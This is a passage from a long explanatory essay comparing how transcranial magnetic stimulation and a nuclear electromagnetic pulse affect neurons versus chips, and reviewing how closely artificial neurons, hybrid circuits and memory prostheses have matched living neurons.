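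Euphoric texts and images are stimuli, however powerful, because they reach the model through its ordinary inputs. Some euphorics are "soft prompts", strings of numbers fed in where the numerical codes for words would normally go. Because these numbers need not match any word, soft prompts count as inputs if the model's interface is drawn at the codes, but as interventions if it is drawn at the text. No euphoric corresponds to caffeine, propofol or LSD, and a model that responds to euphorics still doesn't respond to these drugs. The model responds to the euphoric images, while people see only random noise and don't respond, which is the reverse of the woman's situation with coffee.

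## Electromagnetic pulses in neurons and in chips

In *transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS), a coil held against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces a current in the brain and makes neurons fire. It can make a person's thumb twitch without any decision to move it. TMS dates from 1985, and doctors now use it to treat depression, among other conditions. TMS and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon are both interventions, but TMS makes neurons fire easily, while a nuclear pulse with an electric field hundreds of times stronger can wreck electronics and leave the people nearby unharmed.

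### How a magnetic pulse makes neurons fire

The stimulator sends a burst of current through the coil, which produces a magnetic field of about a tesla within roughly a tenth of a millisecond. The scalp and skull barely weaken this field, as *Advancements in Clinical Applications of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Using Different Coil Configurations* notes. While the magnetic field is changing, it creates an electric field that runs in circles around it. If the magnetic field *B* changes equally everywhere inside a circle of radius *r*, the electric field along the circle is:

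*E* = (*r*/2) × *dB*/*dt*

A magnetic field that rises by 1 tesla in 100 microseconds induces an electric field of 100 volts per metre (V/m) around a circle with a radius of 2 centimetres. Clinical figures are similar. *Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS) for comorbid major depressive disorder* describes a trial with a target of 114 V/m in the brain, the average in the motor cortex at 120 per cent of the intensity that just produces a twitch, so about 95 V/m is enough to produce a twitch. *Noninvasive Brain Stimulation Techniques and Their Efficacy in Treating Cognition and Memory* gives a typical pulse duration of about 100 microseconds.

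The electric field pushes ions along the inside of a neuron's output fibre, or axon. This has little effect in the middle of a long, straight axon, because as much charge leaves each stretch as enters it. But at an ending or a sharp bend, charge builds up and shifts the voltage across the membrane. If the shift is large enough and in the right direction, sodium channels open and a spike begins.

Researchers still disagree about where this happens. In the 2022 consensus paper *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, Siebner, Funke and colleagues consider the endings of insulated axons within the cortex the most plausible site. Another possibility is where axons bend in the white matter just below. Experiments on isolated nerves support both, since bending or cutting a nerve moved the starting point of the spike to the bend or the cut end. The cell body is less likely because it charges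 more slowly and has a higher threshold.

The angle of the field also affects how strong it must be to activate a neuron. Weise, Worbs and colleagues (2023), in *Directional sensitivity of cortical neurons towards TMS-induced electric fields*, simulated 299 detailed neurons in fields from many directions. The angle between the field and the neuron's long axis explained 71 to 99 per cent of the variation in the average threshold, depending on the cell type and the shape of the pulse. Large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex needed a field about 15 per cent stronger across them than along them.

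Once some axons have fired, the activity spreads through their synapses for several milliseconds. Its effect on behaviour depends on where the coil is. A pulse over the motor cortex makes muscles twitch on the opposite side of the body. A pulse over the visual cortex can produce phosphenes, flashes that people see without light entering the eye. Rapid pulses over the speech areas of the left frontal lobe can stop someone mid-sentence until the pulses end. TMS also fires inhibitory neurons. Siebner and colleagues describe how a pulse too weak to move the hand can shrink the twitch from a stronger pulse a few milliseconds later.

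The coil also clicks loudly and taps the scalp, so TMS is partly an ordinary sensory stimulus. The woman with the electronic brain would hear the click and feel the tap, and the muscles of her scalp might twitch. But her thumb would stay still, because her chips have no axons for the field to act on.

### How a nuclear pulse damages electronics

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2025) gives engineers who test equipment a standard description of the nuclear pulse. The pulse begins when a weapon explodes more than 30 kilometres up and its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in the same direction, and the resulting current radiates a pulse towards the ground. An explosion at 500 kilometres exposes everything within about 2,500 kilometres of the point below it to the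 pulse, but no blast or heat reaches the ground.

The standard early pulse has this electric field, with *t* in seconds:

*E*(*t*) = 50,000 × 1.3 × (e^(−40,000,000*t*) − e^(−600,000,000*t*)) V/m

It rises in 2.5 nanoseconds, peaks at 50,000 V/m and stays above half its peak for 23 nanoseconds.

Any conductor in the pulse's path acts as an antenna. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, calculated peak currents of up to hundreds of amperes in wires 100 metres long. The current flows along the wire into whatever is connected to it, and electronics that work at a few volts may receive hundreds or thousands of volts.

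The mildest result is *upset*, a temporary error. A false signal might change a number in memory or freeze a program until someone restarts it. *Latch-up* is more serious. Many chips contain layers of silicon that form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground. A voltage spike can turn this switch on, and it stays on until the power is cut. The pulse only triggers the fault, and the energy that overheats the device comes from its own power supply. Savage and colleagues describe short circuits of this general kind as a reason equipment is more vulnerable when running.

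*Burnout* is permanent damage from heat or arcing. Savage and colleagues calculated that heat spreads less than 2 micrometres through silicon in 10 nanoseconds. A cube of silicon about 3.6 micrometres across weighs 10⁻¹⁰ grams, so roughly a ten-millionth of a joule would heat it to its melting point. The whole pulse carries 0.114 joules through each square metre, about a million times the energy needed to heat the cube that much.

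That is still very little energy for a human body. Savage and colleagues note that someone a mile from a 10-kilowatt FM radio transmitter is exposed to as much about every three minutes, and they report that the pulse is generally considered harmless to people. It endangers electronics because the energy arrives very quickly and the parts that absorb it are very small.

They also think that an electronic wristwatch would survive because it is too small to collect much energy. An artificial brain is small too, so the woman would not necessarily collapse. But her brain would need many more long connections than a watch. Suppose her scalp and skull reduced the field to a twentieth of its strength, or 2,500 V/m. A 10-centimetre wire between chips at the front and back of her head could still pick up 250 volts for a few nanoseconds. Chips that run on about one volt might not survive this unless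 her surgeons had protected them.

### Strength and duration

| | TMS, in the cortex | Early nuclear pulse, in air |
|---|---|---|
| Electric field | About 100 V/m | 50,000 V/m |
| Duration | About 100 microseconds | About 23 nanoseconds |
| Field × duration | About 0.01 V·s/m | About 0.001 V·s/m |
| Magnetic field | About 1 tesla | 0.00017 tesla |

The nuclear pulse has 500 times the electric field of TMS, but TMS lasts more than 4,000 times as long. This matters because a membrane takes time to charge. *Chronaxie Measurements in Patterned Neuronal Cultures from Rat Hippocampus* treats the membrane as a capacitor and derives the voltage that a pulse of duration *t* needs in order to fire a neuron. In terms of the electric field, the formula is:

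*E* = *E*₀ / (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

*E*₀ is the weakest field that would fire the neuron if it lasted indefinitely, and *τ* is the time constant of the membrane. When *t* is much shorter than *τ*, the bottom of the fraction is very close to *t*/*τ*, which gives:

*E* × *t* ≈ *E*₀ × *τ*

For very short pulses, a pulse that lasts half as long must be twice as strong. Siebner and colleagues give time constants of around 150 to 300 microseconds for the axons that TMS fires. With *τ* at 200 microseconds and a threshold of 100 V/m for a 100-microsecond pulse, *E*₀ is 39 V/m and *E*₀ × *τ* is about 0.008 V·s/m. A pulse of 23 nanoseconds would therefore need about 340,000 V/m inside the cortex, nearly seven times the peak of the nuclear pulse in air.

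This extends a rule for microseconds down to nanoseconds, so it needs an experimental check. *Damage-free peripheral nerve stimulation by 12-ns pulsed electric field* reports that an isolated nerve fired only when 12-nanosecond pulses exceeded 330,000 V/m, or about 0.004 V·s/m. It also lists earlier results from muscle and heart cells, which range from about 0.003 to 0.1 V·s/m, so the rule is only approximate. But integrating the standard waveform over the whole nuclear pulse gives 0.0015 V·s/m, which is below all of these thresholds even if the body did not weaken the field.

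In fact the body weakens it a great deal. Tissue conducts, so charges gather at its surface and cancel most of the electric field inside. *FDTD Simulation of Exposure of Biological Material to Electromagnetic Nanopulses* explains that it is practically impossible to measure the field inside a sample during such a pulse, so researchers have to calculate it. A rough estimate treats the head as a sphere of conductivity *σ*:

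*E*(inside) ≈ (3*ε*₀/*σ*) × *dE*/*dt*

Here *ε*₀ is the electric constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre, and *E* is the field outside. While the outside field climbs to 50,000 V/m, the field inside multiplied by its duration adds up to 3*ε*₀ × 50,000/*σ*. With a conductivity of 0.275 siemens per metre, a common value for grey matter, this is about 0.000005 V·s/m. The pulse's magnetic field, *B*, also induces an electric field, as a TMS coil does. On a circle of radius *r* = 10 centimetres, this adds (*r*/2) × *B*, or about 0.000008 V·s/m. Both figures are around a thousand times smaller than the figure for TMS. A standing body can collect tens of times more than a sphere, but the result would still be far below the TMS figure.

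The nuclear pulse also has a slower part, which, after its sharp start, changes slowly enough for the body to cancel almost all of it. IEC gives this part a peak of 100 V/m in air and a duration of 693 microseconds. After the start it falls by at most 100,000 V/m per second, and the formula for a sphere gives a field inside of only about 0.00001 V/m. Its field in air times its duration is greater than that of TMS, but this product overstates the danger to neurons because it leaves out the cancellation.

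Experiments on animals are a reason for some caution about calling electromagnetic pulses harmless. *Transient biological response of human mesenchymal stem cells* notes that relatively few studies have tested very short, powerful pulses and that their findings partly conflict, although most of the animal studies showed no effects. *Lipid Peroxides Mediated Ferroptosis in Electromagnetic Pulse-Induced Hippocampal Neuronal Damage* describes damage to neurons in rats after 400 pulses of 400,000 V/m. *Alterations in the Temporal Variation and Spatial Distribution of Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability* reports changes in the barrier between blood and brain after 1,000 pulses of 100,000 or 400,000 V/m. Each pulse in both experiments lasted 500 nanoseconds. For a single pulse at 400,000 V/m, the field strength multiplied by the duration is more than 100 times that of the standard nuclear pulse. These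 results are a reason to be careful with pulse generators, but they are weak evidence that one nuclear pulse would injure a brain.

### The brain's own field and the MRI scanner

Neurons also produce electric fields. When one fires, current flows through the fluid around it and slightly changes the voltage outside its neighbours. The resulting influence of neurons on each other, without any synapse, is called *ephaptic coupling*. The voltage at a distance *r* from a point where a current *I* enters the fluid is:

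*φ* = *I* / (4*πσr*)

A current of 1 nanoampere produces about 6 microvolts at a distance of 50 micrometres, whereas a resting neuron needs a change of roughly 15 millivolts to fire. Many neurons firing together have a larger effect, though their contributions partly cancel because every current that enters the fluid at one point leaves it at another. Fields in active cortex can reach a few volts per metre, and each volt per metre shifts a cortical neuron's membrane voltage by perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 millivolts. A shift this small is rarely enough to start a spike, but it can change the timing of one that was about to happen.

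Ephaptic coupling is strongest where cells are packed tightly. In the hairs that a fruit fly uses to smell, neighbouring neurons inhibit each other although no synapses connect them. In slices of mouse hippocampus, a slow wave of activity can cross a complete cut if the two faces are close enough. It is less clear how much the coupling matters in a healthy human brain. Some theories of consciousness give the brain's field a central role. Even if they are wrong, an engineer has a reason to care about the field, because it is part of how a brain normally works. Chips that exchange only spikes would leave it out. If only part of a brain had been replaced, the living neurons next to the chips would also lose whatever influence their old neighbours' fields had on them.

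An MRI scanner exposes the whole head to a steady magnetic field, usually 1.5 or 3 tesla and sometimes 7 or more. This is stronger than the field of many TMS coils, but it does not make the cortex fire, because only a changing magnetic field induces an electric field. The scanner's smaller, rapidly switched fields induce currents that can stimulate nerves in the trunk, causing tingling or muscle twitches.

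Some people feel that they are spinning as they enter a strong MRI scanner, and their eyes may repeatedly drift and jerk back even while they lie still. The leading explanation is that the magnetic field pushes on currents of ions in the fluid of the inner ear, and the moving fluid bends the sensors that normally detect rotation. People without working inner-ear balance organs don't show these eye movements. The vertigo therefore reaches the brain through sensory nerves and counts as an input. The woman has kept her own inner ears, so she would probably feel dizzy too. The scanner would be a greater danger to her chips, since its radio pulses can heat wires and its magnet can pull on parts that contain iron.

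### One network on several kinds of hardware

The artificial unit described at the beginning had weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.8 and a constant of −1. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it returned 0.3. An engineer could run a network of such units on ordinary chips, on the same chips inside metal cans, or on an optical processor, which uses light to do the multiplications. All three would return 0.3 for those inputs and agree on every other input to within rounding error.

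A pulse could make them disagree. A closed metal case keeps out electromagnetic fields if its walls are thick compared with the skin depth, the distance over which a field fades inside the metal:

*δ* = 1/√(*πfμσ*)

Here *f* is the frequency of the field, *σ* is the metal's conductivity and *μ* is its magnetic permeability. In copper, *δ* is about 0.02 millimetres at 10 megahertz, a typical frequency for the nuclear pulse, and about 1.2 millimetres at 3 kilohertz, a typical frequency for TMS. A chip-sized copper can with walls 0.1 millimetres thick would therefore block most of the nuclear pulse but let most of a TMS pulse through. Inside the can, a one-square-centimetre loop of wiring could pick up about a volt from the TMS coil.

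| Hardware | Nuclear pulse | TMS coil held close |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded chips | May make errors or burn out | May make errors |
| Chips in thin copper cans | Keep working if the wires into the cans have filters | May make errors |
| Optical processor | Light unaffected, but the electronics for lasers and detectors may fail | Light unaffected, but the electronics may make errors |

Equipment also varies in practice. IEC (2002) stresses that some tests and exposures did not make equipment fail, because layout and shielding also affect the result. Savage and colleagues found that, without testing a system, it is very hard to predict when it will fail, even to within a factor of ten.

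The shielded and unshielded chips run the same network, but only the unshielded ones fail in a pulse. The failure is therefore a property of the hardware, because a property of the network would appear in every machine that ran it.

However, that conclusion covers only the first step. Suppose the pulse flips the sign of the middle weight from −1 to 1. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the output is still 0.3 because the middle input is zero. For the inputs 1, 1 and 1, the output should be zero, but it is now 1.3. The hardware determines whether the weight flips, but which answers then change depends on the network, so the same flipped weight would give the same wrong answers on an optical processor.

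A living brain responds to TMS in the same two steps. The shape, insulation and angle of the axons affect which of them fire, and the connections of those that fire determine whether the result is a twitch or a phosphene. If one layer 5 neuron were rotated by a quarter turn, with its connections and signal delays unchanged, it would play almost the same part in an ordinary conversation, but its threshold for TMS would probably change. Two brains could therefore be functionally equivalent at the level of spikes and still respond differently to TMS.

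But hardware and network are harder to separate in a brain than in a computer. Rotating the neuron would also change how its field affects its neighbours, and this effect, called ephaptic coupling, is part of the brain's normal activity. A pulse's effect also depends on what the brain is doing when it arrives. A pulse makes a hand muscle twitch more readily if the muscle is already slightly tense, because neurons in the motor pathway are then closer to firing. Savage and colleagues say the vulnerability of electronics can likewise depend on what the system is doing at the time.

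Despite these complications, a pulse still differs from coffee. The woman's lack of response to TMS shows mainly that her chips lack the long, thin, branching shape of neurons. A metal enclosure changes how a chip responds to a nuclear pulse without changing what it computes, so her collapse would tell an observer very little about her mind before the pulse. Her lack of response to coffee may reveal more, because caffeine acts on chemistry that operates in a brain every day.

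### What an emulation would need

An emulation in a laboratory computer would not respond to a TMS coil as a brain does, but its programmers could simulate the response. They would need to know the electric field at each neuron, which depends on the position of the coil and on how well the scalp, skull, fluid and brain conduct. In *Depression Improvement Correlates With Lower TMS Intensity in a Randomized Trial*, Ganesh, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that standard dosing may produce substantially different fields in different patients because their anatomy differs. The emulation would therefore have to include a model of the emulated person's head, as well as the shape and orientation of every neuron.

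A detailed brain scan would provide much of this. To trace which neurons connect, the scan has to follow each axon, so it also records where the axon bends and ends. TMS may therefore be easier to simulate than a drug, whose effects depend more on receptors, ion channels and other details that the scan mostly misses. But a simulation of TMS can't ignore ion channels completely. *Distinct impacts of sodium channel blockers on the strength–duration properties* describes how experimenters use TMS pulses of different widths to detect drug effects on the sodium channels of axons in the human motor cortex.

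The calculation is slow if every neuron gets a full simulation. Aberra, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid estimation of cortical neuron activation thresholds by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, needed 5 to 15 seconds to find the threshold of one model neuron. They estimate that the precentral gyrus, the fold that contains the motor cortex, has about 154 million neurons. Simulating them one at a time on a laptop would take 24 to 73 years.

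Aberra and colleagues therefore trained artificial neural networks to predict the thresholds. Each network received the strength and direction of the field at points on a grid around one model neuron, with up to nine points along each side, and predicted the weakest field that would make the neuron fire. When trained on a model of one person's head and tested on another's, the networks had an average error below 2.5 per cent and ran 100 to 10,000 times faster than the full simulation. So an artificial network can reproduce how a neuron responds to TMS, even though the coil would not affect the network's own hardware in the same way.

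This method is closer to a scripted response than to a simulation of the whole process. Each network works only for the pulse shape it was trained on, so a coil with a different pulse would require new training. The network also predicts only whether the pulse directly makes a neuron fire, so the emulation would have to calculate how the activity spreads.

The neuron models have limits. Both Aberra's group and Weise's started from the cells of young rats and adjusted them to human proportions. Weise and colleagues found that their average model matched how twitches in 11 people varied with the field's direction. But a simple formula they fitted to their layer 5 cells puts the average threshold at about 234 V/m or more, more than twice the field that produces a twitch in people. Either TMS strong enough to produce a twitch fires only the most sensitive neurons, which is quite possible, or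 the model neurons are harder to excite than real ones. An emulation whose thresholds were too high would fail to respond to some pulses that would make the original person twitch.

The surgeons could fit each of the woman's chips with a small sensor that measures the strength and direction of the electric field. The chip would also store the threshold of the neuron it replaced for each direction and pulse width, and would fire when the field exceeded that threshold. Her thumb would then twitch under the coil as it used to. During a nuclear pulse, the chips would instead have to keep working normally to match a living brain. A metal case around the electronics would help, but the wires from her eyes, ears and spinal cord have to pass through it, and each could carry the pulse inside. Optical fibres would avoid this for most of the distance because they conduct no current. But a device at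 the far end would have to turn the light back into a signal that a living nerve can use, and that device would need its own protection.

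## How closely artificial neurons have matched living ones

The networks that Aberra and colleagues trained only had to predict the field strength that makes a neuron fire. A substitute for a neuron also has to reproduce how it responds to thousands of incoming signals from one millisecond to the next. In principle an artificial network can do this very accurately, and engineers have come fairly close for single cells. They have also wired electronic neurons into living circuits and restored a few lost functions. But they have mostly tested these systems under the conditions they were built for, so there is much less evidence about how closely the systems match living neurons when a drug is added or the temperature changes.

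### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The belief that an artificial network could do whatever a neuron does often rests on the *universal approximation theorem*. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns networks with one layer of units between input and output. Let *g* be a continuous function of *n* numbers, *K* a closed and bounded set of inputs, and *ε* any error greater than zero. Then there is a number of units *N*, with suitable weights and constants, such that for every input *x* in *K*:

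|*g*(*x*) − Σ *v*ᵢ*f*(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)| < *ε*

The sum runs over *N* artificial units of the kind described at the beginning. For each unit, *w*ᵢ · *x* is the weighted sum of the inputs and *v*ᵢ is the weight of the output. *f* can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

*The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Čevora, 2019) concludes that nothing in principle prevents artificial networks from approximating the function that biological neurons perform, and that the remaining question is whether anyone can train them to do it. Its premise that enough units can approximate any function is slightly too strong, because the universal approximation theorem covers only continuous functions and a spike threshold is a jump. This hardly matters in practice, because a network can replace the jump with a very steep slope and be wrong only for inputs extremely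 close to the threshold. A neuron's output also depends on its past, but this isn't a serious problem because the network can take the last 100 milliseconds of input as one long list of numbers.

Training is a bigger difficulty, because the theorem guarantees that good weights exist but provides no way to find them, and training may settle on much worse ones. The theorem also sets no practical limit on *N*, which could be far too large for any computer if the function is irregular and has thousands of inputs.

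For drugs, the important restriction is the bounded set *K*. Suppose *g*(*x*) = *x*² and *K* contains the numbers from 0 to 4. If *r* returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, four units keep the error within 0.25:

*y* = *r*(*x*) + 2*r*(*x* − 1) + 2*r*(*x* − 2) + 2*r*(*x* − 3)

This is a chain of straight lines that meets the curve at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but at *x* = 10 it gives 58 instead of 100. Using eight units with lines half as long reduces the largest error inside *K* to about 0.06 but barely improves the fit outside it, where the value at *x* = 10 rises only to 61.

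A drug usually takes a neuron outside the set in another way, by changing something that was never an input to the network. For example, a network trained on system A without the drug learns 6*u* and has no input for the concentration *c*. An engineer could add that input, and the theorem would then cover every dose up to some maximum, but the engineer would need to train the network on examples from drugged neurons.

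### One cortical neuron as a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network must be to match one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with its full branching shape and 12 kinds of ion channel. They fed this model random synaptic inputs and recorded its voltage and spikes, then trained artificial networks to predict, from the same inputs, its voltage and whether it would spike in a given millisecond. They did the same for the model cell without its NMDA receptors, and for an "integrate-and-fire" neuron, a textbook simplification that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

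| Modelled neuron | Network that fitted well | Score for spikes | Typical voltage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.997 | 1.23 mV |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 | 0.58 mV |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 channels | 0.991 | 0.71 mV |

The score is the probability that the network gives a higher spike likelihood to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the full cell requires five to eight layers. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that these sizes are upper limits, because a smaller network might do equally well with the right design or training.

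NMDA receptors make such a difference because they pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses over the past tens of milliseconds. With only the faster AMPA receptors, the inputs combine more simply.

Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, so removing them from the model is like giving an extreme dose of ketamine. The receptors could not be removed from the seven-layer network in the same way. It has an input for each synapse, but no part that corresponds to the NMDA receptors, whose effects are spread over its weights along with those of every other channel. ELSC's *Paper of the month*, a summary from the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the work took place, notes that the team retrained the network after removing the receptors from the model. This required new data from the altered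 cell, which someone who had only the seven-layer network could not have produced, however well the network fitted the normal cell.

The networks coped well with unfamiliar inputs. In one test, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on random inputs to nine synapses along a single branch. They then activated the synapses one after another at equal intervals, a pattern very unlikely to have occurred in training. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the detailed model's. The journal version also reports good performance on inputs far outside the training range. But all these inputs arrived through synapses, at a cell whose receptors had not changed. In the notation used earlier, the network handled new values of *u* while *θ* stayed the same.

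The detailed model can simulate some changes in *θ*, because a programmer can delete its receptors and run it again. A programmer could also use it to train a network that takes the fraction of blocked NMDA receptors as an extra input. That network could predict the effects of NMDA blockers but not, for example, those of a drug that acts on potassium channels.

### Circuits fitted to recorded cells

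The layer 5 cell was itself a simulation. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues worked from recordings of two living neurons, a pyramidal neuron from a rat's hippocampus and a neuron from the part of the brain stem that controls breathing. Their solid-state neuron is an analogue chip whose transistors pass currents much as ion channels do. They injected a rapidly varying current into each living cell, recorded its voltage for a little under a second, and searched for settings that made the chip's equations reproduce the recorded voltage. They then kept these settings fixed and predicted the cell's response to other currents.

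The predicted voltage agreed with the recorded voltage to 94–97 per cent across 60 patterns of injected current. Spike timing agreed much less closely. On a coincidence score where 100 per cent is perfect and zero is chance level, two examples from the hippocampal cell scored 29 and 43 per cent, and two from the respiratory cell scored 71 and 56 per cent.

Both sets of figures can be right. The voltage percentage is 100 minus the typical error, measured as a percentage of the voltage's full range. Suppose a cell fires five times a second and each spike is a triangle one millisecond wide that spans the full range. A model that matched the cell perfectly between spikes but mistimed every spike would still score 94 per cent. Since neurons communicate mainly by spikes, the coincidence score is a better guide to how a substitute would affect its neighbours. However, random fluctuations shift a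 living neuron's spikes even when it receives the same current twice, so it is hard to know how high a score to expect.

These comparisons used the chip's equations. Abu-Hassan and colleagues separately checked that the equations describe a real chip. They recorded a simpler chip's voltage and used the recording to work out its settings, recovering the best-determined ones to within 4 per cent.

The design is promising for imitating drugs because each type of current has its own circuit. One circuit represents the M current, a potassium current that acetylcholine reduces in living cells, so an engineer could imitate acetylcholine by turning that circuit down. However, the 60 tests varied only the injected current, not the chemistry or the temperature. Turning down one circuit also might not have the right effect. The settings for the largest current each channel can pass were strongly correlated,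 and at least one was practically free to vary, so different settings can fit the same recording but, like systems A and B, respond differently to a drug.

Some artificial neurons respond directly to chemicals. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications* describes one, made of organic transistors, that reproduces 15 of 20 standard features of neurons and changes its firing rate when certain biochemicals are present. As with the artificial synapses that react to dopamine, its sensitivity need not match that of any biological receptor.

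### Electronic neurons in a lobster's stomach circuit

Much cruder devices can work inside a living circuit. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1999) announced that its researchers had removed important cells from the 14-neuron circuit that moves food through a spiny lobster's stomach, which made the circuit's rhythm abnormal. When they connected an electronic neuron built with $7.50 worth of parts, the rhythm returned to normal. They planned to replace the remaining cells gradually, as in Moravec's story. The announcement doesn't give a figure for how closely the restored rhythm matched the original, or describe any test with a drug, a neuromodulator or a change of temperature.

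The electronic neuron was cheap because the researchers had found that a few variables were enough to capture a lobster neuron's activity. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the equations for a version with four:

*dx*/*dt* = *ay* + *bx*² − *cx*³ − *dz* + *I*

*dy*/*dt* = *e* − *fx*² − *y* − *gw*

*dz*/*dt* = *μ*(−*z* + *S*(*x* + *h*))

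*dw*/*dt* = *ν*(−*kw* + *r*(*y* + *l*))

Here *x* is the voltage, *y* a fast current, *z* a slow one, and *w* an even slower process such as the movement of calcium inside the cell. The other letters are constants. Pinto and colleagues connected two of these circuits with an adjustable electrical link. Without the link, the circuits fired irregular bursts independently. A strong positive link made their bursts and spikes coincide, and a negative link made them fire alternately. Pairs of living lobster neurons had behaved similarly.

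This is good evidence that the circuits respond correctly to signals from other neurons. It provides no evidence about drugs, which would probably be a problem because none of the constants in the equations represents a type of channel or receptor. Caesium, which blocks one current in the living cell, might correspond to a change in several constants at once, and nobody could calculate that change from the fit to the undrugged cell. Pinto and colleagues did use a drug, picrotoxin, but only to isolate living cells by blocking some of their synapses. Rob Elson, a neuroscientist on the UCSD team, said the model ignores "all the small cogs" inside the cell, which most drugs act on.

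In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues used a more detailed model. They simulated LP, one of the stomach neurons, with six separate currents based on measurements from crabs, and connected it to a lobster's ganglion through computed synapses. They adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the lobster's own LP neuron, which was still in place. When they then strengthened one of the model's currents, Ih, it fired more spikes in each burst, which held back the living neurons it inhibited and slowed the whole rhythm.

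Changing one current in the artificial cell therefore altered the living circuit, as a drug acting on that current might. But the experimenters made the change by hand and did not compare it with a drug's effect on the living LP neuron. They also did not test the hybrid with a neuromodulator or at different temperatures.

A living circuit can also change after an artificial neuron is connected to it. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder added a model neuron that slowed a lobster's rhythm, and the living part of the circuit sped up over the following hours. An artificial neuron that matches at first may therefore not keep matching. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, however, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected a chip in both directions to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, and the two produced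 a steady, lasting rhythm.

### A cerebellar chip in anaesthetised rats

A rat that repeatedly hears a sound followed by a puff of air to the eye learns to blink when it hears the sound. This learning depends on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (*A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, 2015) built a chip to take over this task from the cerebellum and connected it to three rats deeply anaesthetised with ketamine and xylazine.

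Electrodes picked up activity caused by the sound and the puff just before it reached the cerebellum. The chip contained a single artificial synapse. Each time the chip detected the sound, it started a signal that gradually fell from a height that depended on the synapse's strength. If the signal fell below a threshold while the sound lasted, the chip stimulated the nerve cells that close the eye. A sound with a puff weakened the synapse, so the signal started lower and reached the threshold sooner, while a sound alone strengthened the synapse again.

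The puff came 300 milliseconds after the sound began. The table shows how well the chip detected the two events and what it learned.

| Rat | Sounds detected | Puffs detected | First learned blink | Blinks in last third of training | Average delay after sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 93% | Trial 53 | 45% | 313 ms |
| Second | 40% | 29% | Trial 56 | 22.5% | 342 ms |
| Third | 55% | 43% | Trial 17 | 50% | 169 ms |

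The third rat's chip learned too quickly because it often detected puffs that had not happened. The chip was designed to learn within 60 trials, whereas a rat normally needs 300 to 500. When the experimenters stopped the puffs, the learned blinks disappeared in the first two rats and almost disappeared in the third. In the first two rats, the chip's blinks began slightly too late to protect the eye, whereas an intact animal starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff.

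The anaesthetic had stopped the rats from blinking on their own, even in response to a puff of air, so every blink came from the chip. *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which also used anaesthesia to switch off the natural circuit. Because the drug did not stop the devices, they succeeded as prostheses but failed as copies of a cerebellum, since a rat with its own cerebellum does not show learned blinks under this anaesthetic. This is the closest laboratory parallel to the woman who goes on talking after an injection of propofol.

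The comparison is imperfect because anaesthesia acts on the whole blinking pathway, while the chip bypassed part of it by stimulating the motor cells directly. The drugs could also affect the chip through its inputs. Hogri and colleagues expect the signals in an awake rat to be harder to read, so the chip might work less well once the anaesthetic wore off.

### Memory prostheses

In the hippocampus, which is needed to form many kinds of memory, a region called CA3 sends signals to another, CA1. In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011) fitted a mathematical model to recordings from rats to predict the spikes in CA1 from those in CA3. Electrodes then delivered the predicted pattern to CA1. The rats had to remember a choice over a delay and then make the opposite one. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, rats whose CA3–CA1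 connection had been chemically disabled succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the device and less than 50 per cent without it.

In these experiments, Berger and colleagues impaired the hippocampus with dizocilpine, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, the same receptors that made the layer 5 neuron so hard to imitate. The prosthesis supplied the signals that an undrugged hippocampus would have sent, which cancelled part of the drug's effect. A substitute that matched the rat's hippocampus in every respect would also have failed the memory task under dizocilpine.

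In a similar experiment on monkeys, described in *Facilitation and Restoration of Cognitive Function in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Hampson, Gerhardt and colleagues (2012) used electrodes in the front of the brain to reproduce the firing that normally accompanied a correct choice of picture. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists manipulate brainwaves of cocaine addled monkeys to improve decision making* reports that monkeys on cocaine chose correctly 10 per cent more often with this stimulation than at baseline. The monkeys kept their own prefrontal cortex, so the device assisted the tissue rather than replacing it.

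Tests in people are at an earlier stage. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that models of this type accurately predicted CA1 spikes in eight patients with epilepsy. Stimulation based on a patient's own successful memories also worked better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency. That comparison did not test whether the model would respond to a drug as the patient's hippocampus does. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls memory prostheses still largely exploratory.

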